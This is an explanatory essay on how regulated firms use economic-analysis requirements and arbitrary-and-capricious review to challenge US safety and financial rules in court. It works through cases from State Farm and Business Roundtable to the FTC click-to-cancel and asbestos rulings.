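# Economic-analysis requirements as tools for striking down safety regulation

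## How US safety rules are made, costed and reviewed in court

Federal agencies write most of the detailed safety law of the United States. Congress passes a statute that gives an agency power to act on a danger, such as road deaths or toxic air. The agency then writes rules, which bind the public as firmly as statutes do, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains in *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*. Before a rule takes effect, the agency must often show that it weighed the rule's costs against its benefits. An economic-analysis requirement is any legal duty to assess a rule's costs, benefits or economic effects in advance. A company bound by a rule can ask a judge to cancel it on the ground that the agency did this analysis badly.

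How much do economic-analysis requirements help regulated firms overturn safety rules, and do they help the people those rules protect just as much? In particular, could AI companies use them to challenge a safety rule more easily than the public could use them to challenge the release of a dangerous system?

### From statute to final rule

Car safety is a convenient example because the leading court case on agency reasoning arose from it. In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, under which the Secretary of Transportation issues standards for new vehicles. Each standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. The Secretary must also consider the available safety data and whether the standard is reasonable for the type of vehicle. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does this work for the Secretary.

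Agencies generally make rules under the procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), unless another statute displaces it. The law professor Richard Pierce divides this procedure into three steps in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026): the agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule, takes comments from anyone, and issues the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. An agency can skip notice and comment for "good cause", such as when the delay would harm the public interest. To repeal a rule, an agency must generally follow the same steps (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Regulatory Process Summary*, 2025).

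The courts of appeals have made this procedure much more demanding than the text of the APA. They require the agency to publish a notice that foreshadows the final rule and discloses the data behind it, and to answer every well-supported critical comment in its final statement. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, objected in 2008 that the data requirement does not appear in the text of the APA, though he applied it as precedent. The duty to answer comments is useful to regulated industries. A trade association that files a consultant's study disputing the agency's cost estimate may change the agency's mind. If it does not, the study is still in the record, and the association can use a weak reply to it as an argument in a lawsuit.

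### What a court reads and what it asks

Opponents can sue once a rule is final. A challenger needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the agency caused and a court can remedy. A manufacturer that must pay to comply with the rule usually has it. The default deadline for suing is six years, though many statutes set their own (Congressional Research Service, 2025, *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action*). Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Corner Post*, the six years run from the challenger's injury rather than from the rule's date, so a new company can challenge an old regulation.

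The court ordinarily hears no witnesses and takes no new evidence. The judge reads the record that the agency compiled while it made the rule, which consists of the proposal, the studies, the comments and the agency's explanation. A firm therefore cannot win with a better study that it commissioned after the rule came out, nor can the agency's lawyers make up for a weak explanation by offering a better one in court.

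Judges test the rule for legal authority, for procedure and for the quality of the agency's reasons. They no longer defer to the agency on legal authority, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, including whether a word like "reasonable" or "feasible" requires an agency to weigh costs. They review the agency's reasons more deferentially, at least in principle, under the Administrative Procedure Act's "arbitrary and capricious" standard. Bolinder (2026) argues that this review should stay highly deferential and warns judges against mixing it with the question of legal authority.

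### The seatbelt case

Its modern form dates from 1983. In 1977 the Department of Transportation required new cars to have "passive restraints", devices that protect occupants without any action on their part. Manufacturers could choose between airbags and automatic seatbelts. NHTSA estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, assuming that 60% of new cars would have airbags. By 1981 manufacturers were planning automatic belts for about 99% of cars, and most of those belts would be easy to detach permanently. NHTSA concluded that it could not reliably predict even a 5-percentage-point rise in belt use. The requirement would cost about $1 billion, and the agency repealed it.

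State Farm, a car insurer, sued to keep the rule. The manufacturers' association replied that a repeal deserved the light scrutiny that courts give to a decision not to regulate at all. Justice Byron White (1983), writing for the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*, rejected that argument: the same test applies whichever way an agency moves. The agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it found to the choice it made. White listed four ways in which an agency normally fails:

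- it relied on factors that Congress did not mean it to consider;
- it "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem";
- its explanation runs counter to the evidence before it;
- its decision is too implausible to put down to a difference of view or to expertise.

NHTSA's clearest failure was of the second kind. If detachable belts did not work, the obvious answer was to require airbags, but the agency's statement did not discuss that option at all. The rule's opponents offered reasons in court, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but the Court refused to consider them because NHTSA had not given those reasons itself. All nine justices agreed on this point.

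The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. Surveys found that drivers who already had automatic belts used them at more than double the usual rate. NHTSA thought those drivers were not typical, and the majority deferred to the agency's expertise on that point. But the majority found that NHTSA had not accounted for inertia. A driver must fasten a manual belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it. Between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore belts some of the time, so there was reason to expect a real increase in use. Justice White wrote that an agency may repeal a rule because its benefits are uncertain, but that it must explain the evidence it has, and that reciting the words "substantial uncertainty" is not enough. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this issue, found the explanation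 adequate and added that a change of administration is a perfectly reasonable basis for reappraising a rule's costs and benefits.

Firms now cite this decision against safety rules, but in this case it prevented the repeal of one. The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA, and the Secretary later adopted a new standard that phased in passive restraints over four years from September 1986, as the Department of Justice recounted in a later brief.

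It is uncertain how long the test will stay as strict as it is now. Pierce, who wants to keep it, concedes that a textualist Supreme Court could make a good case for overruling *State Farm*. When Congress wrote "arbitrary and capricious" into the APA, the Court had last interpreted the phrase in 1935. Under that interpretation, a rule survived if the agency's lawyer could suggest a plausible justification. So far, however, the justices have endorsed the duty to give reasons, in *Loper Bright*, and in 2025 they unanimously relied on its corollary, that an agency must explain a change of position.

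### What a court can order

The APA's review provision says a court "shall" "set aside" unlawful agency action. Courts have long read this as a power to vacate a rule, which cancels it and stops the agency from enforcing it against anyone. The agency may try again with better reasons, but that usually means another round of notice and comment, and nobody has to comply in the meantime. Some courts instead remand without vacatur, which leaves the rule in force while the agency repairs its explanation. *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes this as a limited exception that lower courts generally accept and the Supreme Court has never ruled on. For a firm that wants to avoid compliance costs, which order the court issues can matter as much as whether it finds the rule unlawful.

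Vacatur itself is now in dispute. The Justice Department has argued since 2018 that courts may grant relief only to the parties in a case. When it made this argument at the Supreme Court in 2022, Chief Justice John Roberts called it "fairly radical" and joked that appeals judges in Washington vacate regulations "five times before breakfast". Then in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Court restricted nationwide injunctions, which bar officials from applying a policy to anyone, and the government's argument about vacatur began to look stronger. In October 2026 the administration asked the justices to settle the matter in *Department of Health and Human Services v. Texas Medical Association*. Supreme Court Report (2026), a docket-tracking site, estimated a 76% chance that they would take the case.

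If the government wins, a bank that defeats a rule on capital reserves might free only itself, and its competitors would have to sue too. The people a rule is meant to protect could lose more. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of fishermen who think a wastewater rule is too lax. An order covering only the fishermen would not help them, because the agency does not regulate fishermen. They need the court to set aside the whole rule. Justice Kavanaugh made this argument for keeping vacatur in a separate opinion in *Corner Post*.

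### Adding up costs and benefits

Cost-benefit analysis adds up a rule's good and bad effects, in money where possible, and compares the totals. For example, a hypothetical rule requiring guards on factory machines might cost $60 million and prevent 8 deaths each year. If each death prevented is valued at $13 million, the benefits are $104 million and the rule passes. It would fail if it prevented only 4 deaths, because the benefits would then be $52 million.

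The $13 million is the value of a statistical life, not the price of a particular person's life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $130 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which is regularly updated for prices and incomes, sets the value at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

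Timing matters as well. Analysts discount future benefits, counting a dollar of benefit later as worth less than a dollar today. Suppose the $60 million bought protection against a slow cancer instead, so that each year's spending prevented 8 deaths twenty years on. The outcome would then depend on the discount rate:

| Invented rule costing $60 million a year | Benefits, in today's money | Result |
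|---|---|---|
| 8 deaths prevented now | $104 million | passes |
| 4 deaths prevented now | $52 million | fails |
| 8 deaths prevented in 20 years, discounted at 2% | $70 million | passes |
| 8 deaths prevented in 20 years, discounted at 3% | $58 million | fails |
| 8 deaths prevented in 20 years, discounted at 7% | $27 million | fails |

White House guidance from 2003 used discount rates of 7% and 3%, and a 2023 revision changed them to 2%. President Trump then ordered a return to the 2003 text, as EDGI, an environmental data group, reports in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

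Some benefits are hard to quantify, such as avoiding the pain of an injury or maintaining the public's confidence in a product. An agency can describe these benefits in words, or it can run a break-even analysis to work out how large they must be for the rule's total benefits to equal its costs. If the machine guards prevent only 4 deaths a year, the unquantified benefits must be worth at least $8 million a year. In the seatbelt litigation, the break-even point was a rise of 13 percentage points in belt use.

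A challenger can dispute any of these inputs. A manufacturer might argue that the agency ignored a study estimating that the rule would prevent 4 deaths rather than 8, or that the agency's own evidence contradicts its cost estimate. The judge is not supposed to redo the calculation, and the rule should survive if the agency explained why it chose 8. But the prospect of a lawsuit can influence which numbers an agency is willing to use. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance that had valued a child's life at twice an adult's, up to about $26 million, and PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* gives litigation risk as one of the reasons.

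### Where the duty comes from

An economic analysis may be required by the President, by the courts' general rule that agencies give reasons, or by a particular statute. A challenger can directly enforce all of these requirements in court except the President's. Lisa Robinson of Harvard's school of public health notes that Executive Order 12866 has required agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office, reviews these assessments. Under its terms, the order creates no right that a private party can enforce in court, so a firm cannot win by showing that an agency disobeyed it.

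Judges do read the regulatory impact analysis that the order requires, because it goes into the record. In it, an agency sets out the costs, benefits and alternatives of a large rule. When the Court explained in *State Farm* why NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags, it quoted the agency's own impact analysis, in which NHTSA had accepted that airbag technology was sound.

Challengers can turn a flaw in such an analysis into a legal claim by arguing that the agency breached its reasoned-decision duty, which courts enforce through arbitrary-and-capricious review. The duty applies to agency rules generally, whether or not Congress mentioned costs. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court relied on it to fault the EPA for declining to consider cost at all. The drawback for challengers is that courts defer to the agency when they apply this review.

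A challenger has a stronger case when a statute requires economic analysis, because a court can strike down the rule if the agency did not do the analysis Congress required. The federal appeals court in Washington struck down a rule on shareholder voting for this reason in *Business Roundtable* (2011). How much stronger the case is depends on the statute's wording, which ranges from requiring the agency to consider economic effects to requiring that benefits justify costs.

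## Statutes that order economic analysis

In 1996 Congress added one sentence to several of the laws under which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates stock markets, public companies and investment funds. When the SEC makes a rule and has to decide whether the rule serves the public interest, it "shall also consider" whether the rule will promote "efficiency, competition, and capital formation". Capital formation means companies raising money from investors. The sentence does not mention costs or numbers, and it sets no test that a rule must pass. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, nonetheless relied on it to reject three SEC rules between 2005 and 2011.

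These rules dealt with company boards and savings products, not safety, and their costs and benefits were mostly financial. The same is true of the rules that three other appeals courts canceled or sent back in 2025, which covered stock-market data and consumer subscriptions. But these cases are the clearest examples of firms using an economic-analysis requirement to defeat a rule.

### A duty to estimate costs

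The first case concerned mutual funds, which pool savers' money and usually pay an outside company, the adviser, to manage it. In 2004, after enforcement cases over late trading and other abuses, the SEC voted three to two to tighten the conditions for certain transactions in which an adviser might profit at the savers' expense. To make these transactions, a fund would need an independent chairman and a board with 75% independent directors. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued and established standing as an investor that wanted to buy shares in funds that did not meet the new conditions.

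Chief Judge Douglas Ginsburg's opinion for the D.C. Circuit in *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2005) sided with the agency on most points. The SEC had the legal authority to impose the conditions and had given good reasons for wanting independent directors. It did not have to run an empirical study first, and it could discount one that Fidelity Investments had commissioned, because the study's authors admitted that other differences between funds might explain their results.

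The SEC lost on costs. It had said it had no reliable basis for predicting which of three ways funds would choose to meet the 75% condition. Ginsburg answered that it could still have given a range. The agency had also noted that an independent chairman might hire more staff, but it had not estimated the cost, although it could easily have done so for a single fund. Ginsburg held that the statute obliged the SEC to determine a rule's economic implications "as best it can".

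In a short phrase, Congress had told the SEC to consider whether a rule promotes efficiency. The court took this to mean that the SEC must estimate what the rule costs, even if the estimate is imprecise. Courts could now strike down a rule because the SEC had not made that estimate.

Ginsburg supported the point with a 2004 decision in which the same court had told an agency to "hazard a guess" when estimates conflict. Public Citizen, a consumer group seeking stronger safety rules, had won that case against a rule on truck drivers' hours. The Chamber later used the precedent against investor protection.

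The court sent the fund rule back to the SEC. Within weeks the agency replied that it had considered the court's points and that the rule needed no changes. The Chamber sued again. In April 2006 the court effectively threw out the 75% requirement but gave the agency 90 days to take public comment on costs, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Business Groups Win Second Fund Director Independence Rule Challenge* (2006).

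### The missing baseline

The next rule, the SEC's Rule 151A, covered fixed indexed annuities. Insurers sell these savings contracts with a guaranteed minimum return and pay extra interest when a stock index rises. State insurance regulators already supervised them. The rule would have treated most of them as securities, subject to federal disclosure law, and a group of insurers challenged it.

In *American Equity v. SEC* (2010), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the SEC could reasonably classify the contracts this way, but it rejected the agency's economic analysis. The SEC had argued that the rule would increase competition by ending uncertainty about the contracts' legal status. The court replied that any rule would end the uncertainty, and so would a formal decision not to regulate. The SEC had also predicted that fuller disclosure would help buyers choose, but it had not examined how much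 disclosure state law already required, so it could not tell whether the federal rule would improve anything.

The SEC argued in court that the statute had not required this analysis for Rule 151A. The judges would not consider the argument, because the agency had done the analysis when it issued the rule and had not called it optional. A court can therefore strike down a rule over an economic analysis that the agency did voluntarily.

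In 2009, the D.C. Circuit only sent the rule back to the SEC. After an insurer asked for a rehearing, the court canceled the rule in *American Equity Investment Life Insurance Company v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2010). The judges weighed the seriousness of the defect against the disruption that canceling the rule would cause. The SEC was still studying state law and could not know whether its findings would support the rule. Canceling the rule would disrupt little, because it had not taken effect and state regulation would continue. This reasoning favors firms that sue early, since a court can cancel a rule most easily before anyone has started to comply.

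### Rule 14a-11

Shareholders elect a public company's directors, but most vote by returning a form the company sends out. That form normally lists only the board's candidates. A shareholder who wants to nominate someone else must prepare and send separate materials and pay for a campaign.

Rule 14a-11, which the SEC adopted in August 2010, would have required companies to list some shareholders' board candidates on the company's proxy form. To qualify, a shareholder or group had to have held at least 3% of the votes for three years and could not be seeking control of the company. The company had to list at most one such candidate or enough to fill a quarter of the board, whichever was greater. The rule did not apply where state law or the company's governing documents barred shareholders from nominating directors.

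A month earlier, in the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress had expressly authorized the SEC to write such a rule. The commissioners still split three to two. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, and the Chamber of Commerce sued that September. The SEC suspended the rule while the case was pending, so it never took effect.

In *Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Ginsburg (2011) wrote that the SEC had failed "once again" to assess a rule's economic effects. He had sat on the panels in both earlier cases, *Chamber of Commerce* and *American Equity*. Eugene Scalia, later Secretary of Labor, argued for the challengers in all three.

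Ginsburg found that the SEC had framed costs and benefits inconsistently. The agency recognized that election contests might distract managers, but it did not count this cost against the rule because it attributed the distraction to shareholders' existing right under state law to nominate directors. Yet it counted the benefits of contested elections, which flow from the same right. A consistent analysis would have estimated how much distraction and benefit the rule would add.

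He also faulted the agency for leaving a large cost unquantified. The Chamber had told the SEC that recent election contests cost larger companies between $4 million and $14 million, and smaller ones between $800,000 and $3 million. The SEC offered no figure of its own. It replied that boards might choose not to fight, because directors may not spend company money without a good-faith purpose, and that the 3% threshold would keep nominations rare. Ginsburg saw no evidence that boards ever hold back for this reason, and noted that the rarity of contests does not make each one less expensive. The court had asked for a range in 2005, and the SEC had the material for a rough one. It expected 45 companies a year, apart from investment funds, to receive nominations. If every board fought, the Chamber's figures would put the total between $36 million and $630 million a year.

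The SEC also contradicted itself about how often shareholders would use the rule. It predicted 51 cases a year, including those at funds, and relied on infrequent use to argue that costs would be low. But when it counted the savings on printing and postage, it cited comments that predicted heavy use, including a survey in which about 15% of listed companies expected a nomination. Ginsburg accepted 51 as a reasonable forecast. He objected to the switch between forecasts and to the SEC's failure to ask how many contests under the rule would replace ones that shareholders would have run anyway.

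The complaint about unanswered comments is less convincing. Business groups warned that union and state pension funds would threaten to nominate directors to win concessions, such as better benefits for unionized workers. The SEC answered that the three-year holding period would favor committed investors and that disclosure would alert other shareholders to a nominator's narrow interests. Ginsburg conceded that the agency "did not completely ignore" the problem, but accused it of "ducking serious evaluation".

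Lastly, he found too little support for the SEC's central prediction, that the rule would improve boards and raise share value. The agency had relied on two studies. Cernich and colleagues had studied boards with some dissident directors, and Mulherin and Poulsen had studied the effect of election contests in general. Several commenters had submitted contrary research, including a report by Buckberg and Macey.

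| Study | What the SEC did with it | What the court did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cernich and colleagues, 2009 | Relied on it, but called its long-term findings "difficult to interpret" | Called it "relatively unpersuasive" and cited the SEC's own caveat |
| Mulherin and Poulsen, 1998 | Relied on it | Called it "relatively unpersuasive" without discussing its contents |
| Buckberg and Macey, 2009: companies where dissidents won seats did 19% to 40% worse than their peers over two years | Discounted it along with other critical studies, citing later research, the authors' own caveats and problems of method | Faulted the SEC for discounting the critical studies, without examining whether its objections were sound |

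The SEC itself had called the evidence "mixed". Ginsburg concluded that such evidence did not sufficiently support the prediction, and the court vacated the rule.

### Did the court go too far?

Critics say that the judges replaced the SEC's judgment with their own. Mongone, in *Business Roundtable*, described the decision as a new level of judicial scrutiny. The critics' best evidence is in the table, particularly when compared with the 2005 case. In 2005 Ginsburg let the SEC dismiss a flawed industry study and acknowledged that an agency may sometimes act on "informed conjecture". Six years later he faulted the agency for dismissing industry's studies on similar grounds, and decided for himself that the SEC's own two studies were weak. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, a court is supposed to ask only whether a reasonable agency could have read the evidence as this one did. Since there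 were studies on both sides, the SEC's reading seems to meet that test.

Few new rules could meet the standard if courts applied it everywhere. Nobody can measure a rule's effect on company performance before the rule exists. Costs such as legal fees and postage are easier to predict, and the companies that pay them have a strong incentive to submit figures. An agency that needs better than mixed evidence of benefits will tend to abandon rules whose benefits are real but hard to measure. Also, the statute required the SEC only to "consider" economic effects.

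The court's defenders start from the same statute, which required the SEC to do economic analysis. The agency had already lost two cases over the same statutory phrase, and the two dissenting commissioners had criticized the rule on both theoretical and empirical grounds. The court could find most of the faults without second-guessing the SEC's expertise. Using one forecast for costs and another for benefits is an error by any standard, and the SEC already had the data on campaign spending. The court asked for an estimate of that spending or a reason why none was possible, and it did not demand proof that the rule's benefits exceeded its costs.

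The defenders are right about the contradictory forecasts and the missing cost estimate, and the critics are right about the studies. But the court did not say which faults were serious enough to justify vacatur on their own, so the next challenger could cite all of them. Such litigation favors the challenger anyway, because the agency has to defend every important step in a long analysis, while a firm may need to find only one serious mistake.

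The court struck down Rule 14a-11 for poor cost-benefit analysis. *The Long Road Back* (2012), a law review article, calls the rule "clearly flawed" but doubts that poor cost-benefit analysis was the reason.

### What the SEC changed

The SEC did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. In March 2012, its economists and lawyers issued guidance for staff who write rules. Under the guidance, each rule should include a statement of why it is needed, a baseline, a discussion of alternatives, and an assessment of costs and benefits, in numbers where possible. Economists should join the work early, before the main choices are settled. *The Long Road Back* argues that these changes were unlikely to fix the weaknesses in how the SEC makes rules, because they dealt mainly with economic analysis.

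The reforms at least addressed the error in *American Equity*. By 2023 the SEC usually described what the market would look like without a new rule, including the effect of existing rules, and measured costs and benefits against that baseline. Firms then began to challenge how the agency drew its baselines.

### The 2025 rulings

On October 13, 2023, the SEC adopted two related rules at one meeting. The first required lenders of securities to report their loans, and the second required large investors to report short sales, which are bets that a share price will fall. Short sellers borrow the shares they sell, so the two markets overlap heavily. In its economic analysis of the lending rule, the SEC left the short-sale rule out of the baseline on the ground that it was still a proposal, although the SEC adopted it about 75 minutes later.

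Three associations of investment funds sued. In *National Association of Private Fund Managers v. SEC* (2025), the Fifth Circuit held that the SEC should have considered the rules' combined economic effect, and called the agency's approach "a short-cutting fiction." The court rejected the other challenges, including a claim that the two rules contradicted each other. It stressed that its holding was limited, and accepted for the sake of argument that an agency can usually leave proposals out of a baseline.

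The court remanded both rules without vacatur, which left them in place, because it saw a serious possibility that the SEC could justify them with a better analysis. But the agency now had new leadership. Miller, in *SEC Eyes Changes to Short Sale Rule After Hedge Funds' Court Win*, reported that Chairman Paul Atkins planned to "evaluate" the rules, and quoted a prediction that the SEC might withdraw the short-sale rule. Congress had ordered short-sale reporting, so if the SEC withdrew the rule, it would have to write a replacement or ask for a change in the law. Remand without vacatur can therefore still lead to the end of a rule if the officials who reconsider it oppose it.

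A month earlier, the Eleventh Circuit's *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025) had dealt with an estimate that turned out to be badly wrong. The Consolidated Audit Trail is a database that lets regulators trace stock trades. The SEC's forecasts date from 2016:

| | SEC estimate, 2016 | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building the database | $37.5 million to $65 million | $518 million by the end of 2022 |
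| Running it for a year | $36.5 million to $55 million | nearly $200 million in 2023 |

In 2023 the SEC approved a plan for sharing these costs that let stock exchanges pass their whole share on to brokers, although earlier orders had said that both would pay. Commenters asked the SEC to update its 2016 economic analysis. It declined because that analysis had rested on the information available at the time, and only supplemented it. A brokers' association and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued. The court found both the cost-sharing and the economic analysis arbitrary and vacated the order. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Wins Case Over SEC Audit Trail Funding* (2025) reported that the court delayed the effect of its ruling until 60 days after its formal mandate, which gave the SEC time to do a new analysis.

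The dispute continued into 2026, when the same challengers petitioned against a later SEC order. SIFMA, a securities-industry association, supported them and asked for a stay in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026). The *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (2026) also backed the petition.

### A missing document

In July 2025, a court struck down the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) "click-to-cancel" rule for a more technical reason. The rule covered subscriptions that renew unless the customer objects. It would have required sellers to disclose the terms, get clear consent, and make canceling at least as easy as signing up. An alarm company, the Chamber of Commerce and several trade associations challenged it.

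The FTC Act requires two economic analyses, a preliminary one for the public to comment on and a final one with the finished rule. An amendment to an existing rule is exempt from both if the FTC estimates its effect on the economy at less than $100 million a year. When the FTC was amending a rule from 1973, it estimated that the effect would be below this threshold, so it skipped the preliminary analysis.

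An administrative law judge, an official who hears evidence within the agency, then tested that estimate. The FTC had counted 106,000 affected businesses, so a total of $100 million would be about $943 per business, or less than 23 hours of professional help at the lowest hourly rates. The judge found it unrealistic to expect businesses to comply for less. Nearly all of them could conceivably have been complying already, but that would have contradicted the FTC's claim that abuses were widespread. Other agencies can face the same problem, because evidence that a dangerous practice is common also implies that many businesses have to change, which raises the cost of the rule.

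The FTC accepted the finding and published a final analysis, but it never did the preliminary one. The Eighth Circuit's *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* held that this broke the law. The FTC argued that the error was harmless because its lowest estimate of the rule's benefits was seven times its highest estimate of the costs. The court answered that businesses had lost the chance to comment on the costs and benefits of alternatives, and that those comments might have changed the outcome of a three-to-two vote. The judges also feared that an agency could avoid the requirement in future rules by starting with an unrealistically low estimate.

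The court vacated the whole rule six days before the compliance deadline. The FTC had asked it to exempt only the parties to the case, but the judges said this was not feasible for such a broad rule. Mayer Brown's *Click-to-Cancelled! Eighth Circuit Vacates Federal Trade Commission's Revised Negative Option Rule* (2025) noted that consumers kept some protection because the 1973 rule, a federal law on online subscriptions and various state laws remained in force. The FTC had estimated that the new rule's benefits would far exceed its costs, but the court vacated it because the agency had omitted a document, without deciding whether the rule itself was reasonable.

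### How wording changes the review

The FTC Act forbids courts to review the "contents and adequacy" of the FTC's economic analyses, and lets them set aside a rule only if the agency "failed entirely" to prepare one. A poor preliminary analysis would therefore have been safe from this challenge, although the businesses could still have attacked the rule's reasoning. The text of the SEC's statute requires less of the agency but does not limit judicial review in this way, and judges have used it to examine individual studies, forecasts and footnotes.

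In *Statutory Rulemaking Considerations and Judicial Review of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2018), Reeve Bull and Jerry Ellig examined 33 appellate opinions and found that courts generally reviewed an agency's economic analysis more closely when the statute gave more specific instructions about what to consider. The sample is small, and firms choose which rules to fight, so the statutes' wording may not explain the whole difference. But the finding fits the way judges justify close review. In *Business Roundtable*, Ginsburg stressed that the SEC had a "unique obligation" to consider economic effects, in addition to every agency's duty to give reasons.

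A challenger does not need specific statutory wording to win, however. The Eleventh Circuit decided the audit-trail case under the Administrative Procedure Act alone and expressly declined to reach the arguments based on the securities laws. The agency breached its ordinary duty of reasoned decision-making by refusing to analyze an eightfold cost overrun. A statute like the SEC's helps most when the agency's mistake is less obvious, because the challenger can then argue that Congress specifically required the missing analysis.

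## What safety statutes say about cost

In *Business Roundtable*, the SEC lost under a statute that required it only to consider economic effects. Safety statutes are often more definite about cost, but they differ widely. The Clean Air Act forbids the government to consider cost when it sets limits on common pollutants. The main worker-safety law allows rules to impose any cost that an industry can bear. Other laws require the agency to compare a rule's cost with the harm it prevents. Whether a rule can be struck down for being too expensive therefore depends on the statute.

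### Clean air

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must set national limits for common air pollutants at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with "an adequate margin of safety". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), business groups argued that the EPA had to weigh the cost of those limits when setting them. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Supreme Court, held that the text "unambiguously bars" the agency from considering cost at that stage. Cost can matter only afterwards, when states choose how to meet a limit and the EPA decides how strictly to enforce it in places that cannot meet it.

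Industry groups sued again in 2024, as did several states, after the EPA lowered the annual limit for fine particles, or soot, from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter of air. The agency had kept the limit at 12 in 2020, when its panel of outside scientists could not agree. After newer studies came out, a largely new panel unanimously favored a lower limit, and most members recommended one between 8 and 10. The EPA at first defended the rule, but in November 2025, under a new administration, it asked the D.C. Circuit to vacate it, partly because the agency had ignored costs.

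In June 2026 the court unanimously rejected the EPA's attempt to abandon its soot rule, as Daly (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*. The challengers in *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) had argued that the EPA had to consider cost when deciding whether to revise a limit, even if *Whitman* barred it from doing so when choosing the new number. They relied on the Act's requirement that the EPA revise its limits "as may be appropriate", because the Supreme Court had, since *Whitman*, read "appropriate and necessary" elsewhere in the Act to require attention to cost. The judges replied that considering cost at either stage would influence the limit, and that the Act ties "appropriate" to protecting public health.

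The industry groups also objected to the baseline. They said the EPA had exaggerated the rule's benefits by assuming that no area had air cleaner than the old limit, when most areas did. The court accepted the assumption, as it had accepted a similar one in 2012. A weak baseline was one reason the SEC's annuity rule was struck down, but the SEC had to consider economic effects, whereas the EPA did not have to show that its rule's benefits were worth the cost.

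That leaves firms to dispute the science, on which courts defer heavily to the agency. The EPA chose 9 because it is slightly below 9.3, the lowest average pollution level in the main US studies that linked soot to harm. Industry thought the evidence supported 10. The court upheld 9, though it accepted that the record could have supported other numbers.

The ban on considering cost also restricts an administration that wants weaker limits. The EPA cannot raise the limit from 9 back to 12 because 9 is expensive. It would have to write a new rule and defend it on health grounds. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program expects that, unless the agency appeals, it will face more pressure in the meantime to identify the areas that miss the new limit.

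### Cotton dust

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gives cost a limited role. When the government regulates a toxic substance at work, it must set the standard that best protects workers' health "to the extent feasible". In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited cotton dust in textile mills, where it causes brown lung, a disabling disease. Manufacturers argued that OSHA also had to show that the benefits justified the costs. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981). It held that "feasible" means capable of being done, and that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it put workers' health above every other consideration except whether the protection was achievable.

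Under this test, OSHA asks whether an industry can afford a rule, not whether the rule is worth the money. A rule can therefore pass this test and fail a cost-benefit test, or fail this one and pass the other. A rule that cost a large, profitable industry $500 million a year and prevented 10 deaths would fail a cost-benefit test, at $50 million per death, but it would be feasible if the industry could pay and stay in business. A rule that prevented 10 deaths for $20 million would easily pass a cost-benefit test, but it might not be feasible if it bankrupted a small industry.

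A year earlier, in the benzene case (*Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*), the Court had set aside OSHA's limit on benzene, which causes leukemia. The lead opinion held that the agency must first show a "significant risk" at existing exposure levels. Employers therefore often have more to gain by disputing the size of a danger than the cost of removing it.

The cotton dust opinion also noted that some other safety laws target only "unreasonable" risks, and that these do require "a generalized balancing of costs and benefits". The EPA used a law of this type when it tried to ban asbestos.

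### Asbestos

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), the EPA could restrict a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk", but it had to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would protect people adequately. The agency began work on asbestos in 1979, and an expert panel reviewed more than a hundred studies. In 1989 it issued a ban on almost all asbestos products, to take effect in three stages by 1996. It estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future lives the same way as future money.

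Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit vacated the rule. Judge Jerry Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, worked through the EPA's own estimates product by product:

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost of the ban | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23 million to $34 million | $72 million to $106 million |
| Pipe | 3 | $128 million to $227 million | $43 million to $76 million |
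| Coatings | 3.33 | $46 million to $181 million | $14 million to $54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4 million to $5 million | $7 million to $8 million |
| Gaskets | 32 | $207 million to $263 million | $6 million to $8 million |

Smith declined to set a maximum price for saving a life, but he took such figures as proof that the EPA had "basically ignored the cost side". The bans on pipe and shingles are hard to defend on these numbers because, even without adjusting for decades of inflation, their cost per life saved is several times the $14.2 million that the Department of Transportation uses today.

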